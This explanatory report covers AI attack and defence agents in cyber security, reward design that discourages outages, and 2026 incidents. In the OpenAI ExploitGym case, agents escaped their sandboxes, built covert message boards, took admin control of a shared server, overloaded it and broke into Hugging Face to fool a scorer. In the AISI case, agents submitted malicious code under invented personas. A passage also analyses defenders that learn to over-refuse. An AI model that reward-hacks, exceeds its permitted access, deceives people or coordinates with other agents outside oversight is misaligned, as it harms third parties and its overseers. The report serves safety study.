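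During development, blocked attackers also escalated by widening their targets to include the platform that ran the exercise, its management network and the defender's own machine. A successful attack on the platform could have taken down every network it hosted, so a strong defence of the intended target may have pushed the attacker towards one whose loss would do more damage. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to add explicit limits to the attackers' instructions. Each result comes from at most a handful of runs, and newer models are considerably stronger, so the exact scores matter less than these behaviours.

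### Co-training language models for safety

Developers also co-train language models to make them safer. The attacker writes prompts to get a harmful answer, and the defender has to avoid giving one. Two such methods, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, update both sides' weights by reinforcement learning. According to Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, the main difference is that Self-RedTeam has a single model play both roles, while MAGIC uses separate models so that learning to attack does not interfere with learning to defend.

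A defender penalized only for harmful answers can learn to refuse everything. This over-refusal amounts to denial of service for users with harmless questions.

A designer can prevent this by mixing in harmless requests and taking points away for refusing them. Suppose a harmful answer loses the defender $c$ points and a needless refusal loses it $d$. If a request is harmful with probability $p$, refusing is the better choice when

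$$pc > (1-p)d, \quad \text{that is, } p > \frac{d}{c+d}$$

If the penalties for answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equal, the defender should refuse any request that is more likely harmful than not. If the penalty for answering a harmful request is nine times larger, the defender should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

If the attacker also earns points when the defender refuses a harmless request, it learns to write harmless questions that sound dangerous. This can help reduce over-refusal by giving the defender practice on the cases where it is most likely to happen.

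The share of requests that are attacks matters as much as the penalties. Suppose that a phrase appears in 20% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. If half of the training requests are attacks, a request with this phrase is harmful about 95% of the time, and the defender rightly learns to refuse it. In everyday use, perhaps one request in a thousand is an attack, and about 98% of the requests refused for containing the phrase would be harmless. A defender may therefore need further adjustment to ordinary traffic after co-training, even if it made few mistakes in training.

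ACEA, released in September 2026, is an arena for testing attackers and defenders that other people have built. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt, and the defender can block it, rewrite it or filter the reply. A separate language model, the target, holds made-up secrets such as account numbers, so the judge can check whether a leak is real. Between rounds, the arena can send each side hints based on what has happened so far, but it never changes any weights.

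ACEA's scoring deals with the same problem that stalled the attacker in CyberBattleSim. An attacker that the defender always blocks gets no information about which of its attacks are good. ACEA therefore still runs blocked attacks on the target, withholds the target's answer, and scores the attacker on how harmful that answer would have been. The defender's score is the amount of harm it removed. Both sides can score highly in the same round, so the game is not zero-sum.

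Shen and colleagues also distinguish attacks the defender blocks from attacks the target refuses. In one battle of thirty rounds, a very simple filter had a defence rate of 100% without blocking anything, because the target refused every attack. With a weaker target, attackers got past the same kind of filter in 63% to 70% of rounds, while a three-stage filter stopped them all. Results varied a good deal between repeated runs, and one pairing gave attack success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. The rates cover whole battles, so they can't show whether the two sides were escalating or settling down.

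ACEA's scoring also does little to check over-refusal. The judge grades how precise the blocks are, but every round starts with a message from the attacker, and none includes a request from an ordinary user. A filter that blocked every message would therefore remove all of the harm and get full marks for doing so.

### Why a runaway could hardly have appeared

Traffic can grow out of control only if the agents can send more of it. In the CyberBattleSim and brute-force experiments, the two sides take turns with one action each, so neither can respond to the other by acting more often. The attackers also have no action that overloads a server, so they could not learn to flood one.

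Larger simulated networks don't necessarily give the agents more freedom. To handle networks of up to 20,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik limit the agent at each step to the few devices that look most relevant. The number of devices grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so at the lowest setting it would be five out of 20,000. This makes training practical, but it also prevents it from finding any strategy that depends on acting across the whole network at once.

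The training runs were also short. Kunz and colleagues trained their agents for 300,000 steps, equivalent to 150 full episodes, whereas Le and Stadler used four million steps to train a single defender against a scripted attacker. The language-model agents on realistic networks could act freely and simultaneously, but they did not learn from one contest to the next. An arms race that takes weeks of mutual learning would not show up in either kind of experiment.

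Loss of service gets the least attention. The CyberBattleSim results show only whether the network stayed above 60% availability, and the brute-force study mentions collateral harm but gives no figure for it. Exploitability does not measure the effect on users, and counting captured flags can make a total shutdown look like a perfect defence. The Hack The Box contests that Balassone and colleagues ran are a rare exception because availability counted towards the score, but those matches were short.

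## Outages and uncontrolled attacks on real systems

Attack agents have taken down a real server at least once, in July 2026 at OpenAI, during the company's own hacking tests. No defence agent was opposing them. Defenders also caused outages that autumn, when governments and companies rushed to fix flaws that AI had helped to find, but people made those decisions. Neither case was a contest between two learning agents like those in the models and simulators.

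### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a specific software flaw into a working attack and prove it works by retrieving a hidden flag. Each agent works in a sandbox, which is supposed to isolate it from the internet and other agents. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for these tests to see the most a model can do.

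The sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and the agents came to use it as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left a note on the server on 12 May, during a training run, asking for a file it couldn't get. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to leave their own.

The hacking tests then led to an outage:

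| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the ExploitGym run and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| Late on 4 July | The server becomes unavailable after sustained heavy activity by the agents |
| 5 July | Staff find the intrusion and take the server offline |
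| 6 July | A rebuilt server comes online |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |

The staff who investigated the first alert had noticed the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders of incident response still did not know about it, or see why it mattered, when the server was rebuilt more than a week later.

The outage was a side effect of the agents' activity. Their tasks did not reward them for it, and they needed the server themselves. When it failed, they lost their message board, and staff trying to restore the server discovered the intrusion. This is the route to denial of service in which heavy activity unintentionally overloads a system, much as WENDIGO's queries used up its target's memory.

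OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also attributes the outage to the high volume of activity. But they had only one transcript from before 6 July, and their remit did not include checking OpenAI's report. The explanation therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's account, which gives no traffic figures for the outage.

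OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. But other research jobs at the company installed software from the same server, so agents working on one test could interrupt unrelated work.

The agents faced no learning defender, only monitoring tools and people on call, who left the run alone for a week after the first alert. In terms of Richardson's equations, the defender's reaction was close to zero, and the load came only from the agents.

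By the following week, on 20 July, one part of the rebuilt server had accumulated about 20 million files and folders, an average of roughly 17 new ones per second over two weeks. About 1.2 million of them belonged to a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the rest came from normal use of the server, and that over 90% had to do with cheating on hacking tasks. OpenAI's timeline of key events lists no second outage.

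Posting on the new board slowed after the first few hours. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, so the second three hours added only 765. Traffic peaked on 11 July, after OpenAI had launched further batches of agents, and dropped after many runs ended at once early the next day. The number of agents that people chose to run seems to have affected traffic more than any runaway reaction between the agents.

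### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass their tests without solving the tasks as set, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking. Many had little chance of passing any other way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

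An agent given an impossible task scores 0 if it follows its instructions, however long it works. Searching for a way to cheat has a higher expected score, even if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, and the score doesn't count any damage the agent causes along the way.

OpenAI let some of the agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up on the message board.

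Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to change the time shown on a post on a practice social network, but the page offered no way to do it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

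After the tests resumed, about 1,200 agents joined the new message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes the break-in mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

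The second explanation fits the agents' own messages better. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked another company to get around that check. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

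Some agents did try to cause outages that week, though only of their own targets. They volunteered to crash the programs they were supposed to attack, in the hope that easier versions would load. If this didn't work, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents recruited volunteers who had little chance of passing anyway, and argued that the information would help hundreds of others.

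As an invented example, suppose a volunteer has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the group would gain 0.5 passes and lose the volunteer's 0.01. Here the agents pursue the outage as a means to another goal, even though nobody rewards the outage itself. The targets were test programs, so no users depended on them.

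Almost all of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from the week after the package server failed. Agents running before and after that week probably had the same motives, since they were working on the same test. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

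OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

### The AISI incident

Similar behaviour appeared later that month in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), this time on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

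In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but a human maintainer refused it. Another agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm and describes no loss of service. Its staff ended all the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert on 28 July, although the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

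In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people.

### Outages from the rush to patch

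In October 2026, defenders deliberately took real services offline. PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) attributes their discovery to OpenAI's technology, while *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that several organisations, including the security company Wiz, received credit.

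PHP's maintainers warned users on 20 October and released a fix the next day. By then, governments and companies were shutting down hundreds of their own websites, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). Attacks had already begun, although one security company told Greig it had not yet seen any succeed.

A website owner deciding whether to shut down a site faces much the same choice as a defence agent deciding whether to restore a server. If a takeover would do 100 times as much damage as a day offline, shutting down for the day is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover that day is above 1%. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, added firewall rules against the new attacks that night, so the sites it protected had less reason to shut down.

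A month later, on 17 November, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified communication failed during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to the patching that followed the October alert. Clayton said some systems did not "come back up" as expected.

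*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption to the NSA's network lasted three days. Even after the network was working again, the agency staggered staff arrivals because logging in put the most load on the system. In CAGE 2, by contrast, restoring a machine causes no such rush of logins.

AI is linked to the NSA outage only indirectly, through the discovery of the flaw, since nobody has reported that an AI agent chose or installed the patch. Even that link is slightly uncertain. Clayton pointed to the October alert, which covered flaws that AI had helped to find, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote the day after the outage that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw in question.

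Several other large outages happened in the same week, with no such link to AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give the causes that the organisations stated:

| Date (November 2026) | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, later traced to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
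| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft and the aviation agency also denied that AI was responsible. Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed AI in a television interview, but he was relying on one unnamed person in the technology industry. These cases show how often ordinary changes break large systems, but they are not evidence that AI-driven attack or defence does so.

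Faster attackers can lead to more patching outages even if the patches are no worse. Suppose an untested patch breaks a system 5% of the time, and a week of testing reduces this to 1%. Suppose also that attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting the flaw during that week, and that a break-in does as much damage as a broken system. Testing first is then better, with a total risk of about 3%, compared with 5% for patching at once.

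Now suppose AI raises the attackers' chance to 10%. Testing first then carries a total risk of about 11%, so the owner should patch immediately, even though this raises the chance that the owner breaks the system from 1% to 5%.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, which puts anyone slow to install the patch at risk. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told them that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

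### Escalation between different owners

The race to patch already involves attackers and defenders from different organisations, but people take most of the actions, at least on the defending side. Software would escalate by itself only if one owner's attack agent and another owner's defence agent kept adapting to each other. That happened in none of the incidents above, so this kind of escalation remains a forecast.

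Forecasters describe a scenario in which several countries' agents target the same networks and cause widespread outages that none of those countries intended. Even allied governments can be reluctant to tell each other where they are operating, which makes such collisions harder to avoid. Small errors could also spread between agents faster than people can respond, as happened between automated trading programs in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

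Simpler attack and defence programs have caused large outages before. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about 10% of the computers on the internet and caused widespread disruption. In 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and left customers' computers restarting over and over. Both cases are precedents for the damage learning agents could do, but neither involved escalation, because neither program was adapting to an opponent.

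In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write that AI systems already interact and cooperate, but claim only that they "potentially compete at machine speed". Their opening example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million agent accounts and about 17,000 people behind them. The agents there were posting messages rather than fighting over a system, and the main harm was a leak of private data from a badly configured database.

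They also note that advanced agents still struggled to plan over the long term and recover from errors. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step break-in but had trouble getting into a well-protected network with active defenders. These were reasonable grounds for doubt when the paper came out on 6 July. A week later, the agents from OpenAI's tests had divided work among themselves for days and broken into Hugging Face's live systems.

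The same applies to forecasts of when agents will be able to run whole attacks for weeks or months without human involvement. A simple extrapolation from early 2026 gave an estimate of 2028 to 2030, which looks rather late after the events of July.

The closest example so far of both sides adapting also comes from OpenAI. On 6 July, its staff brought the rebuilt server online with tighter limits on access and requests. The tests resumed the next day, and by just after midnight on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Later that day they also found a new way to leave each other messages. OpenAI had wiped the old messages, but some of the agents ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message boards existed. Staff tightened the defences once and agents responded once, which is far too little to tell whether such a contest would keep escalating, cycle or settle.

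A sceptic can point out that people still determine the speed of most responses. OpenAI took eight days after the first alert to shut down the server, AISI took about an hour to stop its tests, and the NSA took most of a week to recover from a patch. A defender that reacts this slowly and sends almost no traffic of its own cannot take part in a runaway escalation that unfolds in seconds.

Slow human responses are a good argument against mutual escalation at present, but a weaker one against outages, because they also give agents more time to overload a system. The server at OpenAI failed after its defenders had done too little, and the agents kept adding to the load for a week while people could have stopped them.

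Defenders also have good reasons to keep people involved. A defence agent that wrongly shuts down a bank or a hospital seriously harms its owner, while an attacker usually loses little when an agent makes a mistake. Organisations may therefore automate attack sooner than defence, and for a time one-sided overload would be the more likely danger. If attacks then come too fast for people to answer, defenders will have a strong incentive to let agents respond on their own, and both sides could start reacting at machine speed.

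## Reward designs that make outages less attractive

When agents react at machine speed, people may be too slow to stop a bad decision, but designers can reduce the risk beforehand by changing what an agent gains or loses from an outage. There are several ways to do this, none of which removes the risk completely.

### A price on downtime

The simplest design deducts points for every step on which a service is down. The theft example shows how large the charge has to be. There, the attacker could knock out the monitoring before it stole the data, which raised its expected return from 1.0 to 3.9. The outage was therefore worth 2.9 points. If the monitoring stays down for the 20 steps of the theft, the outage stops paying once the charge per step is above

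$$\frac{3.9 - 1.0}{20} = 0.145$$

In the version where the attacker earned 0.5 points per step for taking a website offline, the penalty would have to be about 0.44, because most of it would offset that reward.

Suppose the designer sets the charge at 0.15, just above the break-even point. The attacker expects 0.9 points with the outage and 1.0 without it, so it leaves the monitoring alone. But this depends on the designer's estimate that the outage raises the chance of theft to 0.6. If the true figure is 0.62, the outage returns 1.1 points and the attacker causes it again. The same happens if the data is worth 10.5 points instead of 10, or if 19 steps without monitoring are enough. The agent learns the real payoffs by trial and error, so it can easily exploit an error this small.

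A more cautious designer could assume the worst case, in which the outage makes theft certain and is worth 6.9 points to the attacker. A penalty of 0.345 points per step would offset that gain over 20 steps. But an attacker that needs only 3 steps without monitoring would lose just over 1 point for a gain of up to 6.9, so the designer would also need a fixed penalty for each outage.

The penalty for accidental outages has to be large, because the agent incurs it only when an outage occurs. The attacker that scanned heavily crashed the server in one out of five episodes and still had an expected return of 1.9. Reducing that return below 1.0 would require a penalty of more than 4.5 points per crash. In a simulator where scanning never overloads anything, the agent would never incur the penalty.

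Very high crash penalties can instead make agents passive. If even careful theft crashes something in 2% of episodes, a penalty of 50 points per crash cancels its whole return, and the attacker does just as well by doing nothing. Defenders can become passive too, like the one in the restore example that ignored every alert once the penalty for downtime was too high.

A larger penalty can also change behaviour far from the event it is meant to prevent. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the winning CAGE 2 defender with different penalties. In one version, they raised the penalty for disrupting the operational server from 10 to 100 and the 1-point penalties to 10, but left the workstation penalty at 0.1. They trained 15 agents against each attacker and compared them using the original scoring. The change made no significant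 difference against the B-line attacker, but the average score against Meander fell from −17.0 to −42.2.

The agents had probably given up the workstations, which now mattered very little relative to everything else. The scores for episodes of 50 and 100 steps imply a loss of about 0.5 points per step over the last 50 steps of the longer episodes. An attacker holding all four workstations that count would account for 0.4 points of that loss per step.

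### Multiplying by availability

Instead of deducting points for downtime, a designer can multiply the whole score by availability. Suppose security and availability each range from 0 to 1, and the designer considers security twice as important. With the sum

$$2 \times \text{security} + \text{availability}$$

a defender that switches everything off scores 2. A defender that stops half of the attacks and keeps the service 90% available scores only 1.9. If the designer multiplies the two numbers instead, the shutdown scores 0 and the working defender scores 0.45.

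DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a multiplied score in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in August 2016, seven automated systems attacked one another's copies of 82 small network services and patched their own, with no human help. Their builders had programmed the strategies, so these were not reinforcement learners, but the scoring raised the same issues. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that they included availability because it is very easy to make a program perfectly secure if it does nothing. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives the basic formula:

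$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

In the final, the organisers scored each service in each round by multiplying 100 by its availability, security and evaluation scores. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the service still worked properly and how much extra time and memory it used. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the team's own attack worked against. A team could therefore earn at most 400 points per service in each round.

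Patching also lost points, because a service's availability was 0 for the round in which a team replaced it. For a team with no successful attack of its own, a secure service earned 200 points per round and a compromised one earned 100. Patching a service before a break-in therefore lost 200 points and was worthwhile only if it prevented more than two rounds of compromise. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services. At that rate, patching everything in advance would be worthwhile only if each vulnerable service would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than eight rounds. Patching after a break-in lost only 100 points, which the team recovered by preventing one further round of compromise.

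The teams handled this trade-off very differently. Price and colleagues describe one team that generally waited for signs of a break-in and another that replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. Team Shellphish (2017) explains in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that it decided to patch nearly everything because it expected rivals to break into about 70% of the services. If that estimate had been right, patching in advance would have been worthwhile after about three rounds of break-ins per vulnerable service.

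The team lost around 17,000 points while its services were down for patching. It also had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it perform too poorly. It came third with 254,452 points, and calculates that it would have come second with 267,065 if it had never patched anything.

Using the published data, *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) estimates that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500, enough for third place. This may be slightly too high, because some attacks that failed against patched services might have worked against unpatched ones. But Mayhem won even though it was out of action for most of the second half.

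The scoring gave teams no reason to shut down their services, but little reason to defend them. This was mainly because a compromised service kept half its points and too few attacks succeeded to make early patching worthwhile, rather than because of the multiplication. In the qualifying round, by contrast, the organisers tested each program against flaws they had planted, and a program that fixed none of them scored 0.

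Including availability in the score also gave attackers a new target. A break-in halved a rival's score for a service, whereas a complete outage would reduce it to zero. One team's attacks therefore went into an endless loop after succeeding, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other services. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to prevent flooding, but this method needed only one attack. Price and colleagues did not measure whether the loops affected the scores. They found that at least two teams had badly slowed their own services with faulty patches. One system withdrew patches that worked perfectly because another service on the same machine was using so much of the processor.

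Some teams also exploited the way the organisers measured performance. The services were so small that even a modest patch could increase their memory use by a large proportion, so the organisers had padded them with an unused document and a useless calculation. These teams removed the padding and used the space and time they saved for general-purpose defences, which the scoring was supposed to discourage.

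Another weakness of multiplication is that once a service is completely down, its score is 0 and further damage doesn't change it. The Cyber Grand Challenge limited this by scoring each service separately and adding up the results. If a designer used a single product to score a whole network, one outage could remove any reason to protect the rest.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The small bonuses that designers add to help an agent learn can create new reasons to cause outages. For example, a defender that earns a point whenever it brings a service back online may learn to take services down so that it can restart them. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state $s$ of the network a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how good the state is, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

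$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential is the number of running services and $\gamma = 1$, the defender loses a point when a service goes down and gains it back when the service returns. Repeatedly restarting services therefore earns no net reward.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

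because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of all final states to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent has no control over the starting state, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the result holds even if the potential is a poor estimate, but that in episodes of finite length the final potential must be zero. Otherwise, an attacker with a potential of 3 for holding stolen passwords could keep those 3 points by stopping there.

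Shaping would help the attack agent that kept scanning the same ports, because repeating a scan doesn't change the state and so earns no bonus. But it also preserves any incentive for an outage that was already in the reward. In the theft example, the attacker would still prefer to take the website offline, by the same 7.9 points. Shaping also can't penalize longer outages more than shorter ones. With $\gamma = 1$ and the number of running services as the potential, an agent loses one point when a service goes down and regains it when the service comes back, whether the outage lasts one step or fifty.

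A defence agent usually sees only part of the network's state, since an infected machine may look clean. The bonuses still cancel out, as long as each potential is added once and subtracted once. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for potentials based on the history of states the agent has visited, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites an earlier extension to partly observed problems. Finding a potential that helps is harder, and Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether designers can construct one for cyber defence.

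Suppose the potential falls by 1 for each machine that the defender knows is infected. If the defender checks a machine and finds an intruder who has been there for some time, it loses a point for checking. It gets the point back when it cleans the machine or the episode ends, so checking can still be part of the best policy. But early in training, the defender may stop checking before it learns that the point comes back. The designer could instead base the potential on the simulator's full information, but the defender would then gain and lose points for events it cannot see, and that information isn't available on a live network.

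A guarantee that a reward change preserves the best policy does not ensure that an agent will find that policy. Dividing every penalty in CAGE 2 by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, yet in the 2023 experiments it lowered the average score against Meander from −17.0 to −43.7. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees hold in modern learning systems, which often rescale rewards during training. Another method converts any bonus into potential form, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work found this method can change the best policy.

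### Sparse and dense rewards

A designer can also leave out most bonuses and penalties and reward only the goal. Bates and colleagues compared such sparse rewards with dense ones in two cyber-security training environments, MiniCAGE and Yawning Titan. In Yawning Titan, the network was a line of 2 to 50 machines, and the attacker tried to spread on 90% of steps and always succeeded when it tried. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or, in the main tests, place a decoy.

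Bates and colleagues trained agents 25 times for each setting and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. Agents with different rewards can't be compared by the points they earn, so the researchers used a ground-truth score, the number of compromised machines. They counted these machines both during and at the end of each step and used the higher number, because an ordinary score would miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step.

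The table shows the average number of compromised machines. The last column gives the average for the worst 5% of results in MiniCAGE.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 for a safe network | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse: both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
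| Dense: complex or standard penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the network is "safe" if no machine is compromised, and the worst outcome is that all of them are. In MiniCAGE, the network is safe only if the attacker is also still in the user subnet, and the worst outcome is a disruption of the operational server.

The best sparse reward has a large advantage in Yawning Titan. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker moved first, the two rewards that included +1 for safety each led to the best possible result in all 25 training runs. No run with a dense reward did. In MiniCAGE, the difference is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for 1.29 and 1.41 overlap slightly. The sparse agents also did worse in bad cases.

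Sparse rewards work only if the agent earns them often enough to learn from them. *Less is more?*, an earlier study by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), included a setting without decoys in which the defender moved first. In that setting, the network could be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker had done nothing, which happened 10% of the time. With 50 machines, an average of 12.7 were compromised under the positive sparse reward, compared with 8.3 under the dense one. Sparse rewards may also be poorly suited to recovery after a large attack, because the agents in these gyms start with a network that is safe or nearly safe.

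The ground-truth score doesn't measure lost service. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on either of the two successful sparse rewards restored a machine on every step, which their rewards did nothing to discourage. When the defender moved first and the reward was +1 for a safe network, the agents placed decoys on 99% of steps and almost never restored anything. The reward was the same in both cases, so whether the agents left machines running depended on whether another defence worked.

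In MiniCAGE, the comparison changes if restores count as outages. Agents trained on the standard reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server less often, but they protected it partly by restoring it repeatedly. The total below assumes that each restore, like each disruption, takes the server offline for one step.

| Reward in MiniCAGE | Disruptions of the operational server | Restores of that server | Total |
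|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a safe network | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| −1 for a disruption | 4.93 | 17.17 | 22.10 |
| Both of these | 2.56 | 7.15 | 9.71 |
| Standard penalties | 0.03 | 11.91 | 11.94 |

By this count, agents trained on the standard reward caused about 18 times as much downtime on the factory's most important server as agents trained on the sparse reward, which gives +1 for a safe network. Agents trained on the sparse reward also restored enterprise machines less often, but people at the workstations would be worse off, with 63 restores per episode instead of 16.

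These averages warrant some caution. On CAGE 2's standard score, agents trained on +1 for a safe network had a mean of −1.37 points per step but a median of −0.97, which suggests that a few results were very bad. Disruptions of the operational server, which Bates and colleagues blame for the bad results, can explain only a small part of the gap, because 0.28 disruptions over 100 steps would lower the mean by less than 0.03 points per step. The attacker may have held servers for long periods in those episodes, which a count of disruptions would not show.

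The reward that penalised only disruptions led to the most disruptions. Bates and colleagues explain that the defender receives these penalties less often as it improves, so it has less to learn from. Designers who want to prevent outages may therefore do better to reward uptime than to penalise only the outages themselves.

One untested possibility is to give the defender a point for each step on which no machine is compromised and every service is running. Switching the network off would earn nothing. In the restore example, a one-step restore would have the same one-third threshold as before, and a three-step restore would never be worthwhile. The designer would not have to set a penalty for restores, much as the convoy's reward needed no separate penalty for each defensive action. But this reward has the same weakness as multiplication. While one machine is compromised, the defender earns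 nothing, so it loses no points by taking down every other service.

### Rewards written by a language model

Choosing reward values by hand is slow, and a language model can choose them from a short description. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 information about a simulated network of 15 machines and a set of rewards written by experts. They then asked it for a "more aggressive" attacker and a stealthy one. The table shows some of the results.

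| Attacker's action | Experts' reward | "Aggressive" | "Stealthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for machines | 1 | 5, plus 2 recurring | 0.5, plus 3 recurring |
| Gain higher access | 20 | 75, plus 25 recurring | 8, plus 25 recurring |
| Final impact | 50 | 150, plus 50 recurring | 15, plus 50 recurring |

The final impact can be either data theft or the encryption of a system, so the reward does not distinguish between stealing data and causing an outage. According to the study's formula, the recurring points count again on every later step. With 50 steps left, one impact would be worth about 2,650 points in the aggressive version and about 2,515 in the stealthy version, compared with 50 in the experts' version. A designer who asked for stealth in the hope of causing less damage would therefore reward damage almost as heavily as in the aggressive version.

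The study does not show how a learning attacker would respond, because only the defender learns and the attacker follows the same script in every version. The defender loses the points the attacker scores by hitting a real machine and gains points when the attacker hits a decoy, so "aggressive" and "stealthy" describe how heavily each attack counts in the defender's reward.

Mukherjee and colleagues also asked the model for a more proactive defender. The experts' reward deducted 20 points for each decoy, but the model's first version added 20 points, plus a recurring 2. After being asked to keep some penalty, the model wrote a second version that deducted 5 points, plus a recurring 0.5. The researchers then tested how long each defender delayed the attacker's first impact in 50 episodes. The table gives the delay, in steps, that each defender achieved in about 95% of the episodes.

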